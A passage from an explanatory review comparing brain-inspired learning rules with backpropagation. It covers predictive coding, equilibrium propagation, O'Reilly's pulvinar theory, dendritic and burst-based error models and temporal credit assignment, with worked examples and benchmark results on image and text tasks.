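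Exact agreement with backpropagation may not be desirable. Whittington and Bogacz point out that a large output variance amounts to assuming that most of the noise is in the correct answers. But in most real data, variation enters at many levels. For example, images of a letter vary in the angle of the strokes as well as in the colour of the pixels. Whittington and Bogacz also trained a small network on pairs of noisy numbers and tested how well it could infer either number from the other. With equal variances, it did nearly as well in each direction as the best method for that direction, while the version closest to backpropagation did well in only one.

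They conclude that the brain is unlikely to implement backpropagation exactly and more likely to use something like predictive coding in which no variance dominates. Such a rule could be better than backpropagation, and researchers who study prospective configuration also argue that letting activity settle first can improve learning. The variances could help too, by giving unreliable signals less influence, but Casnici and colleagues note that learning a full set of variances and correlations takes information from neurons to which a cell has no direct connection. Rosenbaum shows that the variances of the hidden layers have no effect on learning under the fixed prediction assumption, so using that assumption to make predictive coding equal to backpropagation removes one of the features that might have made it better.

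### Equilibrium propagation

Scellier and Bengio introduced equilibrium propagation in 2017. It also lets activity settle by reducing an energy, but it compares two settled states. In the free state the network sees only the input. In the nudged state, a weak force also pulls the output toward the correct answer, so the network minimises E + βL, where L is the loss and β is the strength of the nudge. Each weight then changes according to how differently it affects the energy in the two states:

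Δw ∝ −(1/β) · [∂E/∂w in the nudged state − ∂E/∂w in the free state]

As β approaches zero, this becomes the exact gradient of the loss. Scellier and Bengio used an energy in which connected neurons influence each other in both directions with equal strength. Each derivative is then just the product of two firing rates, and the rule becomes

Δwᵢⱼ ∝ (1/β) · [sᵢsⱼ (nudged) − sᵢsⱼ (free)]

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the firing rates on either side of the synapse. The synapse strengthens if the nudge makes the two neurons more active together and weakens if it makes them less so. No neuron has to send an error, since the difference between the states contains it.

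The general formula also works with other energies, so the chain can keep its predictive coding energy. In the free state, both errors are zero. With β = 0.01, the output moves from 1 to about 1.048 and the hidden unit from 0.5 to 0.519. After division by β, the weight changes are 1.90 for w₁ and 0.494 for w₂, close to backpropagation's 2 and 0.5. If the nudge becomes very strong, the output reaches 2 and the hidden unit 0.9, the same values predictive coding settled on. A weak nudge, like a large output variance, keeps the activity near the forward pass. In both cases, the learning signal is a very small difference that noise could easily swamp.

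Equilibrium propagation also needs two phases. The synapse has to retain some record of the free state until the network has settled again, and some mechanism has to switch learning off during the free phase. Predictive coding needs no such switch, because when no correct answer is supplied, the error neurons' activity drops to zero and the weights stop changing.

### O'Reilly's temporal-derivative theory

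O'Reilly has developed a related idea since 1996, when he derived an algorithm called GeneRec from backpropagation. The network first settles on a prediction, then settles again with the actual outcome completely replacing the prediction, whereas equilibrium propagation only nudges the prediction toward the outcome. A common form of the learning rule compares the product of two connected neurons' activities in the two states, as equilibrium propagation does.

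The chain can show how this works if w₂ is 0.5. With w₂ = 2 the hidden unit and the output would excite each other without limit. Each unit adds up its inputs, and the connection between the hidden unit and the output works in both directions:

h = w₁x + w₂y

y = w₂h

The prediction settles at h = 0.67 and y = 0.33. If the outcome then sets y to 1, the hidden unit also rises to 1. Its rise of 0.33 equals w₂ times the output's rise of 0.67. Backpropagation would use the same product as the hidden unit's error term for that output error. O'Reilly calls the change in activity over time a temporal derivative and argues that it closely approximates the gradient throughout a larger network.

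The theory needs something that supplies first a prediction and then an outcome. O'Reilly's candidate is the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, which lies deep in the brain and exchanges signals with the cortex. Neurons in the pulvinar receive two very different kinds of input:

- Many connections of ordinary strength come from layer 6 of higher cortical areas. In the theory, they build up the prediction.
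- A few very strong connections, sometimes only one per cell, come from layer 5 of lower areas. These neurons fire in bursts roughly every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise inactive. The bursts impose the outcome, meaning what the lower area has actually registered.

In vision, for example, the secondary visual cortex would help predict the activity of the primary visual cortex. Between bursts, the pulvinar would hold this prediction, and each burst would briefly replace it with a copy of the real activity. The cycle takes about 200 milliseconds. The pulvinar sends both patterns, one after the other, back to the areas that made the prediction, without subtracting one from the other. Synapses there learn from the change. Whatever happens next serves as the correct answer, so the theory doesn't require a separate source of correct answers.

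GeneRec still needed a mechanism to signal the network's phase to each synapse. O'Reilly proposes that two enzymes compete there, with CaMKII promoting strengthening and DAPK1 promoting weakening. The same calcium-dependent signal drives both. If CaMKII responds faster, rising activity strengthens the synapse, falling activity weakens it, and steady activity leaves it unchanged. Jang and colleagues found this pattern of changes in an experiment on brain tissue.

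However, the difference in the enzymes' speeds is still hypothetical. Activity presumably also changes when the network moves from one cycle's outcome to the next cycle's prediction, so something must prevent synapses from learning from that change.

### Whether the cortex has separate error neurons

O'Reilly argues that separate error neurons would make the cortex too complicated. The prediction, the outcome and the error would have to travel in different directions between densely interconnected areas without mixing. He cites reviews that found no significant evidence of such separation. In his theory, every neuron always represents the current state of affairs, so signals from higher and lower areas can combine to produce a consistent interpretation.

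He also objects that in the standard predictive coding model only errors travel upward, although higher areas clearly represent the stimulus itself. This objection seems weaker, because predictive coding has value neurons in every layer, so higher areas would represent the stimulus even if they received only errors from below.

Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) present the evidence for error neurons in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, which appeared two months before O'Reilly's paper of June 2026 and so is not a direct reply to it. Researchers have recorded responses to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli in humans, monkeys, mice and birds. In the cortex, pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 appear to signal errors in visual, motor and auditory areas. Error neurons have also emerged in simulated networks that had to save energy. Max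 and colleagues argue that if the cortex has neurons like these, it should make full use of them for learning.

Their own model also removes some of the features that made error neurons implausible. Cells in layers 2 and 3 carry the errors and cells in layer 5 carry the representations, but the cells are not paired one-to-one. The connections between areas follow measurements from the monkey visual cortex and do not form a strict hierarchy. Processing and learning run continuously, without phases. The model can also send representations upward and errors downward, which avoids O'Reilly's objection to the standard arrangement. It still needs two separate streams, so his main objection about interconnectivity still applies.

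A neuron that responds to a mismatch is not necessarily an error neuron. In O'Reilly's theory, activity also changes when the outcome differs from the prediction, so an ordinary neuron could look like an error neuron at that moment. A better test would be to measure the neuron's response once the stimulus is predictable. An error neuron should then return to its baseline however strong the stimulus is, while a neuron that represents the stimulus should keep responding.

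Surprise also differs from the error that drives learning. When Rosenbaum computed prediction errors in a large image-recognition network, their size did not necessarily correspond to surprising features of the image. Cells could therefore respond to unexpected stimuli without supplying the neuron-by-neuron errors that these models need.

The cortex might also get much the same result without computing errors in every area. *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (Fayyazi, Daruwalla and Javadzadeh, 2026) compares predictive coding with deep feedback control, in which a controller sends the output error directly to all layers and pushes their activity toward the target. In a linear network with one hidden layer, such as the chain, the two methods move activity identically if the feedback weights match the forward ones. With two hidden layers they take different paths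 to the same endpoint, and in much deeper networks the endpoints also differ. Evidence that activity settles as predictive coding describes would therefore not show that each area has its own error neurons.

O'Reilly claims that his theory is currently the only sufficient account of how the neocortex learns, a conclusion he calls "deliberately provocative". By his standard, a sufficient account needs a learning method that is powerful enough, known brain circuits that can carry it out, and a detailed description of the chemistry.

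To argue that his learning algorithm is powerful, O'Reilly relies mainly on the success of backpropagation, which it approximates. But an approximation may not work as well, as feedback alignment's failure on ImageNet showed. His group's spiking networks have learned a range of cognitive tasks, which is encouraging but falls far short of what backpropagation has done. The pulvinar's two kinds of input are well established, but the theory still has to show that one carries a prediction and the other the outcome. O'Reilly is most specific about the chemistry, which rival theories explain least, though they could still be correct without explaining it.

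O'Reilly calls for more experiments to decide between the possibilities. One test of his circuit would be to block the bursts from layer 5. If those bursts supply the outcome, the animal should still be able to use predictions it has already learned, but not correct them when the world changes.

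## Models that carry error signals in dendrites

Some models put the error inside the neuron that learns from it, whereas predictive coding puts errors in separate neurons and O'Reilly's theory represents them as changes in activity over time. A pyramidal cell receives sensory input at its basal dendrites and feedback at its apical dendrite, so it can represent its own activity and a teaching signal at the same time, as separate voltages.

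Many of these models build on a rule that Urbanczik and Senn published in 2014. Their neuron has a dendrite, which receives the input, and a cell body, which also receives a teaching signal:

Δw ∝ [φ(u) − φ(v)] · r

Here r is the firing rate of the sending neuron, u is the voltage of the cell body and v is the voltage of the dendrite, adjusted for leakage on the way to the cell body. The function φ converts a voltage into a firing rate. The dendrite's voltage serves as a prediction of the cell's firing rate. Active synapses strengthen when the teaching signal pushes firing above the prediction and weaken when it pushes firing below. Once the prediction is right, the teaching signal no longer changes the cell's firing, and learning stops.

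*Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, an August 2026 review by a group that designed several of these models, argues that dendrites are necessary for powerful learning that is local and needs no phases. Neither Hebb's rule nor a neuromodulator can give a synapse its own neuron's error, so the most natural place for that signal is another part of the same cell. Calling dendrites necessary seems too strong, because Whittington and Bogacz's predictive coding network computes an error for each neuron without them, although its input has to stay constant while activity settles.

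The review also reports that Aceituno and colleagues doubt a neuron can follow this rule, because it would have to compute the difference between two of its compartments and deliver the result to the right synapse. Spikes do travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, where they affect calcium levels and whether synapses strengthen or weaken. Signals from both compartments therefore reach the synapse, but nobody has yet measured whether the synapse combines them as the rule requires.

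### Comparing two plateau potentials

Guerguiev and colleagues trained their network in two phases for each image. In the forward phase, the network sees only the image. The output neurons send their activity back to the apical dendrites of the hidden neurons through fixed random weights, but in the main simulations this feedback does not affect the hidden neurons' firing. At the end of the phase, each hidden neuron produces a plateau potential. The model calculates it by averaging the apical voltage over the last 20 to 30 milliseconds and passing the average through an S-shaped function.

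In the target phase, a teaching current makes the correct output neuron fire at its maximum rate and silences the others. The feedback changes, and each hidden neuron produces another plateau. Leaving out the slope of the activation function, the rule for a hidden neuron's incoming synapses is:

Δw ∝ (α_target − α_forward) · r

The two α terms are the plateaus at the end of each phase. A synapse from an active neuron strengthens if the correct answer makes the feedback stronger and weakens if the correct answer makes the feedback weaker. The difference between the plateaus can be negative even though neither plateau is, which avoids the problem of sending signed errors with spikes.

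In the two-weight chain, the output is 1 and the target is 2. If the feedback weight is 2 and we leave out the S-shaped function, the apical voltage is 2 in the forward phase and 4 in the target phase. The difference of 2 equals the hidden unit's error term in backpropagation. With a feedback weight of −0.3, the difference is −0.3, the same misleading signal as in feedback alignment, so the forward weights have to adapt. In the simulations, they adapted during the first pass through the data.

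The network misclassified 8.3% of new handwritten digits with no hidden layer, 4.1% with one and 3.2% with two. This shows the rule can use hidden layers, but further layers brought no significant improvement.

The plateaus in the model are much simpler than real ones. They reach the basal dendrites instantly, remain stored for up to 60 milliseconds and leave the cell's firing unchanged, whereas a real plateau sets off a burst of spikes. The network learned about as well when each hidden neuron had its own plateau timing as when all were synchronized, but every neuron still needs one plateau before the teaching signal and one after it. Guerguiev and colleagues suggest that inhibitory cells and neuromodulators could control this timing, but acknowledge that this is speculative.

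### Interneurons that cancel expected feedback

In *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm*, Sacramento, Bengio and colleagues (2018) removed the phases by making the comparison inside the apical dendrite. Their circuit adds interneurons, here meaning inhibitory cells that act on their neighbours. These cells learn to predict the feedback from the area above and subtract it, and the feedback that remains is the error.

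Three kinds of synapse learn, all at the same time and without pause:

- **Input to the basal dendrite:** Δw ∝ [φ(u) − φ(v_basal)] · r_below. The synapses change until the basal input alone predicts the cell's firing.
- **Pyramidal cell to interneuron:** Δw ∝ [φ(u_inter) − φ(v_inter)] · r. A cell in the area above weakly pushes the interneuron toward its own activity, and the interneuron learns to reproduce that activity from local input.
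- **Interneuron to apical dendrite:** Δw ∝ (v_rest − v_apical) · r_inter. Inhibition adjusts until the apical dendrite is at its resting voltage.

In the chain, the interneuron learns to copy the output, so both have an activity of 1. Feedback through a weight of 2 excites the apical dendrite by 2, and the interneuron inhibits it by 2, so the dendrite is silent even though the hidden unit is active. If a weak teaching signal then moves the output a tenth of the way to its target, to 1.1, the feedback rises to 2.2 while inhibition stays near 2, which leaves a net excitation of 0.2 in the dendrite. A tenth of that reaches the cell body and raises its activity from 0.5 to 0.52.

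The basal dendrite still predicts 0.5, so the change in w₁ is proportional to 0.02. The change in w₂ is proportional to 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The weak signals have made w₂'s change 10 times smaller and w₁'s 100 times smaller. If the learning rates compensate, w₁ changes by 2 and w₂ by 0.5, as in backpropagation. The example ignores smaller secondary effects, which vanish as the feedback becomes weaker.

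Sacramento and colleagues prove this match for networks with any number of layers, but only if the feedback is very weak and its weights mirror the forward ones. Their simulations used either fixed random feedback, which gives a version of feedback alignment, or feedback trained to reconstruct activity, which gives a version of target propagation.

The same proof shows that each extra layer multiplies the error by the strength of the feedback. If that strength is one tenth, the error two layers below the output is a thousandth of its original size. A higher learning rate can compensate in a noiseless simulation, but in a real dendrite it would also amplify the noise. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* describes it as unclear whether such circuits can send useful errors across more than two areas.

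The interneurons must also match the feedback closely. Excitation and inhibition in the cortex rise and fall together, even within dendrites, and groups of cells could match on average without pairing up one to one. But interneurons combine their inputs nonlinearly, which makes close cancellation hard. The input must also change slowly, or the circuit will compare the inhibition from one moment with the feedback from another.

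### The same idea under stricter biological constraints

Galloni, Peddada and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, tested whether a circuit of this kind can learn with more realistic cells. Rutgers (2026) announced the paper's publication in the journal *Cell Reports* in March 2026. The researchers imposed four constraints:

- Neurons belong to different types with different functions.
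- A neuron's outgoing synapses are all excitatory or all inhibitory, and learning can't change their sign.
- Neurons send signals up and down continuously, with no switch between carrying activity and carrying gradients.
- Forward and feedback connections are separate synapses with separate strengths.

Each of their two hidden layers had 500 excitatory neurons, 50 interneurons that inhibited cell bodies and 50 that inhibited apical dendrites. One interneuron therefore had to help cancel the feedback to many cells. In their method, dendritic target propagation, the uncancelled feedback d both changes the cell's firing and controls learning:

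Δw ∝ d · r

While the receiving cell is active, positive d strengthens a synapse and negative d weakens it. Ordinary target propagation sends targets through a learned inverse, but this method does not, despite its name. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* finds that this method's weight changes are algebraically identical to those of Sacramento's model.

When Galloni and colleagues left the inputs to the dendrite-targeting interneurons at random strengths, these cells cancelled feedback poorly and the network classified digits badly. Training those inputs with a version of Hebb's rule that keeps each cell's total input strength constant fixed both problems. Hebbian learning alone had failed to train the whole network, but it could train the part of the circuit that calculates errors.

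Several rules for the excitatory synapses then worked about equally well, including one based on behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP). In BTSP, first observed in the hippocampus, a plateau potential can change synapses that were active seconds earlier. A rule without even an indirect error signal did worse. At separating interleaved spirals, the method was about as accurate as backpropagation.

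These results are encouraging, but the tests did not always apply all the constraints. Most used feedback weights that mirrored the forward weights. When the researchers fixed the feedback at random values instead, alignment grew worse during training, the opposite of what Lillicrap and colleagues had found. A local rule for learning the feedback weights improved the match. It compares the higher neuron's activity before and after the teaching signal, so it needs some record of the earlier activity. The simulation also calculated the difference between target and output and supplied it to the output neurons. Because no one knows what BTSP does when a dendrite's voltage falls below rest, the BTSP networks used the simpler rule above in those cases.

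### Bursts as a teaching signal

The models so far give a neuron two internal signals but only one output. In 2021, Payeur and colleagues proposed Burstprop, an algorithm that addresses this by using both the single spikes and the rapid bursts that pyramidal cells fire. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* describes the mechanism, in which a single spike or a whole burst counts as one event. Input near the cell body sets the rate of events, which carries the neuron's activity. Input to the apical dendrite sets the probability that an event is a burst, which carries the error.

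Sending both signals along one fibre (multiplexing) works only if the receiving cells can separate them, and synapses with different short-term dynamics could do this. Synapses on the forward path weaken briefly after each spike, so a burst has about the same effect as a single spike and the higher area receives only the event rate. Synapses on the feedback path strengthen with rapid repetition, so bursts affect the apical dendrites in the area below but single spikes have almost no effect.

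The learning rule is:

Δw ∝ (B − P · S) · E

B is the number of bursts in the receiving neuron, S is its number of events and P is the usual share of events that are bursts. E is the synapse's eligibility trace of recent input. A burst strengthens recently active synapses and a single spike weakens them slightly, so the two effects cancel when the share of bursts equals P. If P is 20% and a neuron produces ten events, its synapses stay the same overall if two of the events are bursts, strengthen if four are, and weaken if only one is.

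This gives errors a sign, but noise remains a problem. If each of ten events has a 20% chance of being a burst, the number of bursts varies by about 1.3 on average from one occasion to the next, even with no error. Small errors would disappear in this variation unless the brain averaged over many neurons or longer periods. The spiking versions of these models have learned only small tasks, such as a basic logic function. The versions that learned to classify images replaced spikes with smooth average rates and sent each signal directly, which removed the noise and the need to separate the signals.

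The original algorithm also needs phases, because bursts at the usual rate reach the apical dendrites below and look like errors there. Greedy and colleagues removed this requirement in 2022 by borrowing the cancellation idea. They added a second feedback pathway that responds to events, whether or not they are bursts, and subtracts the expected burst rate. Stuck and colleagues proposed a different fix in 2025 that uses long bursts for positive errors and short bursts for negative ones, though there is little evidence that neurons do this.

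In *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026), Greedy, Zhu and colleagues later proposed that feedback controls bursts by acting on different cell types, which shifts the balance of excitation and inhibition in the dendrite. Their model learns continuously and handles image recognition and tasks with rewards. Galloni and colleagues object that the earlier burst models relied on synapses that separated spikes from bursts more cleanly than real synapses do.

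### Error neurons that use dendrites

The circuit of Max and colleagues, which has error cells in layers 2 and 3 and representation cells in layer 5, also depends on dendrites. An error cell has two compartments. One receives errors from the area above through weighted synapses, and the other receives the slope of the activation function from nearby representation cells. The cell multiplies the two:

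e = f′ · Wᵀe_above

This is backpropagation's formula for δ. The error then goes to error cells in the area below and to the apical dendrites of local representation cells. If p is the prediction in a representation cell's basal dendrite and r its actual activity after the error has pushed it, its synapses change by:

Δw ∝ (r − p) · r_below

For small errors, this is the same rule as in Sacramento's circuit, but the apical dendrite receives an error from other cells instead of computing one. No interneuron has to copy the area above, but the circuit needs the separate error pathway that O'Reilly objects to. It also still needs matching weights, unless the feedback learns them.

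*Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* cites an ongoing study which suggests that errors travel only partway through the higher cortical areas. The review treats this as evidence against standard predictive coding, in which errors travel upward at every level, but not against a circuit in which predictions travel upward and errors travel downward. That distinction is fair, but nobody has yet confirmed that explicit errors travel down through several areas.

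### Learning over time

In speech or movement, a neuron's activity can matter long after it happened. Backpropagation through time treats each time step as another layer. An early event's contribution to a later error depends on the activity at every step in between, so the method has to store the sequence of activity before sending errors back through it. *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time for learning in recurrent neural nets* (2019) calls sending errors backward through time physically unrealistic.

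An eligibility trace avoids storing the full history of activity by carrying the relevant part forward. Consider a neuron that retains 90% of its activity from one step to the next. If it receives an input of 1 through a synapse and the error arrives ten steps later, backpropagation through time multiplies the error by 0.9 ten times, which gives a factor of 0.35. A trace at the synapse that starts at 1 and also shrinks by 10% per step will have fallen to 0.35 when the error arrives. Multiplying the trace by the error gives the same gradient without replaying past activity.

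This only works so simply for one neuron. In a recurrent network, where neurons also feed back to each other, a synapse can affect the output by way of many other cells. An exact method called real-time recurrent learning tracks all these effects as they happen, but it stores one number for every combination of neuron and synapse. A fully connected network of 100 neurons has 10,000 synapses and would need a million such numbers. E-prop, which Bellec and colleagues published in 2020, keeps only the local traces:

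Δw ∝ Σₜ L(t) · E(t)

E(t) is the trace at the synapse, and L(t) is a learning signal sent to the receiving neuron that indicates how its activity affects the current error. The synapse adds up their products over the sequence. E-prop leaves out the effects that pass through other neurons and return later. If one cell briefly activates another that holds the information for several seconds, the first cell's synapses may get no credit, because their own traces have faded.

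Ellenberger and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Backpropagation through space, time and the brain*. They shift the error in time instead of relying only on a trace of the past. Their theory, generalized latent equilibrium, uses prospective coding, in which a neuron's output depends on its voltage and on how fast the voltage is changing:

r = φ(u + τ · du/dt)

If the voltage is 10 millivolts and rising by 0.5 millivolts per millisecond, a τ of 10 milliseconds makes the neuron fire as if it were already at 15 millivolts. In an earlier version of the theory, this head start exactly cancelled the delay caused by the neuron's slow membrane. Signals then crossed the network almost instantly, so the network no longer had to wait for its activity to settle, but it also retained no memory of the past.

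The new theory lets the two time constants differ. If the membrane's time constant is 30 milliseconds and τ is 10, a representation neuron lags behind slow input by about 20 milliseconds and so retains some past input. Its partner error neuron swaps the two values and runs about 20 milliseconds ahead. This lead offsets the lag in the activity, so the synapse can multiply the two signals as they arrive. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* explains that this gives the correct time shift at every frequency but distorts the size of the error. When a representation neuron halves a fast fluctuation, the true gradient would also halve the error at that frequency, but the swapped error neuron doubles it. A later extension by Brandt and colleagues trains the feedback weights to compensate.

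The theory adds a way to send errors through several layers and through time without storing sequences. E-prop's truncated gradient does this only in part. But a neuron can extrapolate only from what is already changing, so it cannot anticipate an error caused by an unrelated event a minute later. It would still need longer-lasting traces or another form of memory for that. Prospective responses themselves are well documented and can arise when a neuron adapts to steady input. Paul Haider, one of the lead researchers, told EBRAINS's *From brains to AI* that the work shows how cortical networks "could approximate" backpropagation through time. The group is now searching brain data for signs that they do.

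### Predictions that separate the models

The models make different predictions about where an electrode or microscope would detect the error signal, and about what would remain there after an animal has learned a task.

| Model | Where the error appears | What recordings should show |
|---|---|---|
| Two plateaus | Only in the difference between plateaus | Plateaus before and after the correct answer become equal with learning |
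| Cancellation by interneurons | Voltage of the apical dendrite | The dendrite stays near rest during predictable feedback, even while the cell fires |
| Bursts | Share of events that are bursts | This share changes separately from the event rate and returns to its baseline with learning |
| Error-neuron circuit | Firing of cells in layers 2 and 3 | These cells fall silent after learning while layer 5 still responds |
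| Generalized latent equilibrium | Timing of error and representation cells | Error cells lead their input and representation cells lag behind theirs |

All the dendritic models need the dendrite's voltage to differ from the cell body's. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) reports on a study that found such a difference, but the difference alone does not show what signal the dendrite carries. The models also all need feedback that differs from neuron to neuron, so the mouse experiment described in MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026) supports them as a group but does not favor any one of them.

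Dendrites could also control learning without carrying errors. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) describes a model in which dendrites and inhibitory cells determine where synapses can change, which protects earlier learning. To distinguish an error signal from one that only permits change, an experimenter would have to show that the dendritic signal predicts whether a synapse strengthens or weakens, not only whether it changes.

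The evidence for the burst models is similarly ambiguous. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* cites recordings from a detection task in which the share of bursts resembled an error signal. *Thalamocortical bursts encode reward contingencies and drive associative learning* studied mice that were learning which of two stimuli brought a reward. It found neurons whose bursts tracked the currently rewarded stimulus, sometimes without a change in ordinary firing. This supports the idea that bursts are a separate channel, but a signal that tracks the reward rule need not be an error signal. If it is one, it should fade once the mouse knows the rule.

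Most of these models approximate backpropagation only if the teaching signal barely changes a cell's firing. In one version of deep feedback control, which sends the output error directly to all layers, the teaching signal largely determines the firing. Aceituno and colleagues analysed recordings from brain tissue and living animals and concluded that teaching signals strongly influence cortical neurons during learning. If that holds up, the proofs that assume very weak feedback may not apply to the cortex, even if its dendrites carry errors.

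Few datasets contain simultaneous recordings from dendrites and cell bodies during learning, so interventions may distinguish between the models sooner. An experimenter could silence the interneurons that inhibit apical dendrites in an animal that has learned a task. If the cancellation model is right, ordinary feedback would then act as a false error, and learned synapses would start to change. If the error-neuron model is right, silencing the error cells should prevent new learning but leave the animal's existing performance intact.

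## How the brain-inspired rules perform against backpropagation in simulation

Few recordings can distinguish between these models, but researchers can simulate each rule to check whether it learns well enough to be a serious candidate. Most of the rules come close to backpropagation on handwritten digits, but this is weak evidence because even simple methods do well on that task. The rules fall further behind backpropagation on harder images and text, and in deeper networks.

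### The ImageNet tests

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), Bartunov, Santoro, Hinton and colleagues ran what they believed was the first test of brain-inspired learning rules on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

They also removed two features that a brain could not easily copy. The first was the shared weights of a convolutional network, because a brain would have to keep many separate synapses at exactly equal strengths. They instead gave each neuron its own weights for a small patch of the image. The second was backpropagation within difference target propagation, which had until then used it to calculate the target for the layer just below the output. They tested a version without it.

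| Method | New images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, convolutional network | 36.1% |
| Backpropagation, separate local weights | 28.6% |
| Feedback alignment | 6.9% |
| Difference target propagation | 1.7% |
| The same without any backpropagation | 0.7% |
| Guessing | 0.1% |

Target propagation probably failed in part because category labels contain so little information. Every photograph of a cat has the same correct output, so the return path has little information for computing what the hidden neurons should have done for a particular photograph. Adding 512 output neurons that carried extra information about the hidden activity improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Direct feedback alignment ran out of memory on the graphics processor because it needs a connection from every output to every hidden neuron, or about 150 million feedback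 weights for the first hidden layer alone.

Bartunov and colleagues warned against dismissing the rules, because engineers had spent years adapting network designs to backpropagation. The warning proved justified a year later, when Akrout and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet using two methods by which feedback weights learn to match the forward ones. The weight mirror reached 76.6% accuracy and Kolen-Pollack learning 76.1%, compared with 77.1% for backpropagation and 1.1% for fixed random feedback. These networks were convolutional, so they kept one of the features that Bartunov's team had removed.

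The Kolen-Pollack network's error signals also became almost identical to backpropagation's. Its success is good evidence that a network can do without weight transport, but we can't infer much from it about whether a really different algorithm could do as well.

### Predictive coding in deeper networks

Predictive coding differs more from backpropagation, and it still falls behind on hard images. *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment* (Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) compares its own hybrid method with the predictive coding scores from a 2024 benchmark by Pinchetti and colleagues. The table gives a nine-layer convolutional network's accuracy on new images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. The last column gives the time for one pass through the Tiny ImageNet training images.

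| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 90.0% | 65.5% | 45.5% | 38 |
| Predictive coding | 75.3% | 39.6% | 21.8% | 158 |
| Incremental version | 79.0% | 44.8% | 26.3% | 303 |
| Nudged version | 87.2% | 58.9% | 31.5% | not timed |
| Kolen-Pollack hybrid | 82.0% | 53.8% | 35.0% | 54 |

The incremental version changes the weights at every step of settling instead of only at the end. The nudged version uses a weak pull on the output, a method taken from equilibrium propagation. A weak nudge brings the weight changes closer to those of backpropagation, which may partly explain the accuracy of the strongest local rule on the two CIFAR sets.

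Ordinary predictive coding becomes less accurate in deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, it scored 81.9% with seven layers and more than six points lower with nine, while backpropagation scored about 90% at both depths.

This happens because the error starts at the output and moves back only one layer per step of settling. It also shrinks with each layer, because each step changes the activity by only a fraction γ of the signal that drives it. If γ is 0.1 and the weights neither amplify nor weaken the signal, an output error of 1 first arrives one layer back as 0.1, two layers back as 0.01 and eight layers back as 0.00000001. The errors grow if settling continues, and once the activity has fully settled they no longer depend on γ. But a network that stops settling soon after the error reaches its first layers barely changes the weights there.

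Running more settling steps is slow on a digital computer because each step takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward and a backward pass, and no step can start until the previous one has finished. In the timings above, ordinary predictive coding used only as many steps as the network had layers and still took four times as long as backpropagation. Casnici and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound, because good accuracy often takes more steps. In a brain, or on an analog chip whose currents settle by themselves, all the neurons would change their activity at the same time, and this slowdown might largely disappear.

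The hybrid avoids most of the wait. It adds connections from the output straight to every hidden layer and trains them with a rule based on Kolen-Pollack learning. The output error travels along these connections and changes every layer's weights. The activity then no longer matches the predictions, so every layer has an error immediately. After one step of settling, the weights change again.

This made training on Tiny ImageNet about three times as fast as with ordinary predictive coding and gave far higher accuracy. Accuracy was still ten points below backpropagation's, and training was about 40% slower, although the code did not yet update all layers in parallel, as the method allows. The hybrid looks more useful for designing chips than for explaining the cortex, where, for every image, a synapse would have to change and then change again after the activity responded.

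In 2025, Innocenti and colleagues used predictive coding to train much deeper networks, with up to 128 layers, by scaling the signals to suit the network's width and depth. These were residual networks, which have shortcuts that let signals bypass layers. The networks were tested on simple classification tasks that need far fewer layers, so although the result removes an obstacle to stable training, it doesn't show that predictive coding can use the extra depth as well as backpropagation does.

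The controller that Fayyazi and colleagues designed to approximate predictive coding has passed only small tests. It classified 97.3% of new handwritten digits correctly, and its weights worked equally well when moved into a predictive coding network. On images of clothing, both the controller and predictive coding became less accurate as networks got deeper. The controller was sometimes more accurate than standard predictive coding, mostly because it moved the output toward the answer in several small stages. Predictive coding improved about as much with the same stages, which increased the computation per image for both methods.

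### Rules that give each layer its own objective

In 2022, Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which has no backward pass. It runs the network forward on two kinds of example, such as an image combined with its correct label and the same image combined with a wrong one. Each layer changes its own weights to raise its "goodness", usually the sum of its squared activities, for correct pairs and lower it for wrong ones. The layer then rescales its activity to a standard length before passing it on, so the next layer cannot reuse the previous layer's goodness to tell correct pairs from wrong ones. A new image can be classified by running the network with each possible label and choosing the label that gives the highest total goodness.

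Updating a layer doesn't require the weights of any other layer. The disadvantage is that, without feedback connections, an early layer gets no information about which outputs would be useful to later layers. Hinton found the algorithm somewhat slower than backpropagation and slightly worse at generalising on several small problems. He did not expect it to replace backpropagation where power is plentiful, but thought it was more promising as a model of the cortex and for low-power analog hardware.

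*Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* also gives each layer its own objective. It trains two spiking networks together, one that maps images to categories and one that maps categories back to images. Each layer learns to make its voltages in the two networks similar for the same image and dissimilar for different images.

With convolutional networks, this method scored 84.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.1% for backpropagation and 72.9% for predictive coding. It is meant to satisfy five criteria of biological plausibility, but it has to compare images in a batch, whereas a brain meets its experiences one at a time. Accuracy dropped markedly when the researchers switched off the part of the objective that pushes different images apart.

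They also tested a rule in which a reward signal controls changes that depend on the timing of spikes. It scored 33.2% on CIFAR-10 and 1.5% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gets 1%. This supports the view that a scalar teaching signal is too weak for large networks, although other rules that use one might do better.

### Text and large language models

The gap between backpropagation and the brain-inspired rules was larger on text than on most of the image tests. The same researchers trained small recurrent networks to predict the next character in the Harry Potter books. Backpropagation got 51.9% right, spike-based distillation 41.8% and predictive coding 38.8%. Spikes probably explain some of the shortfall for spike-based distillation, because backpropagation got only 27.8% when it trained a spiking network. Predictive coding used graded activity, so spikes cannot explain its lower score.

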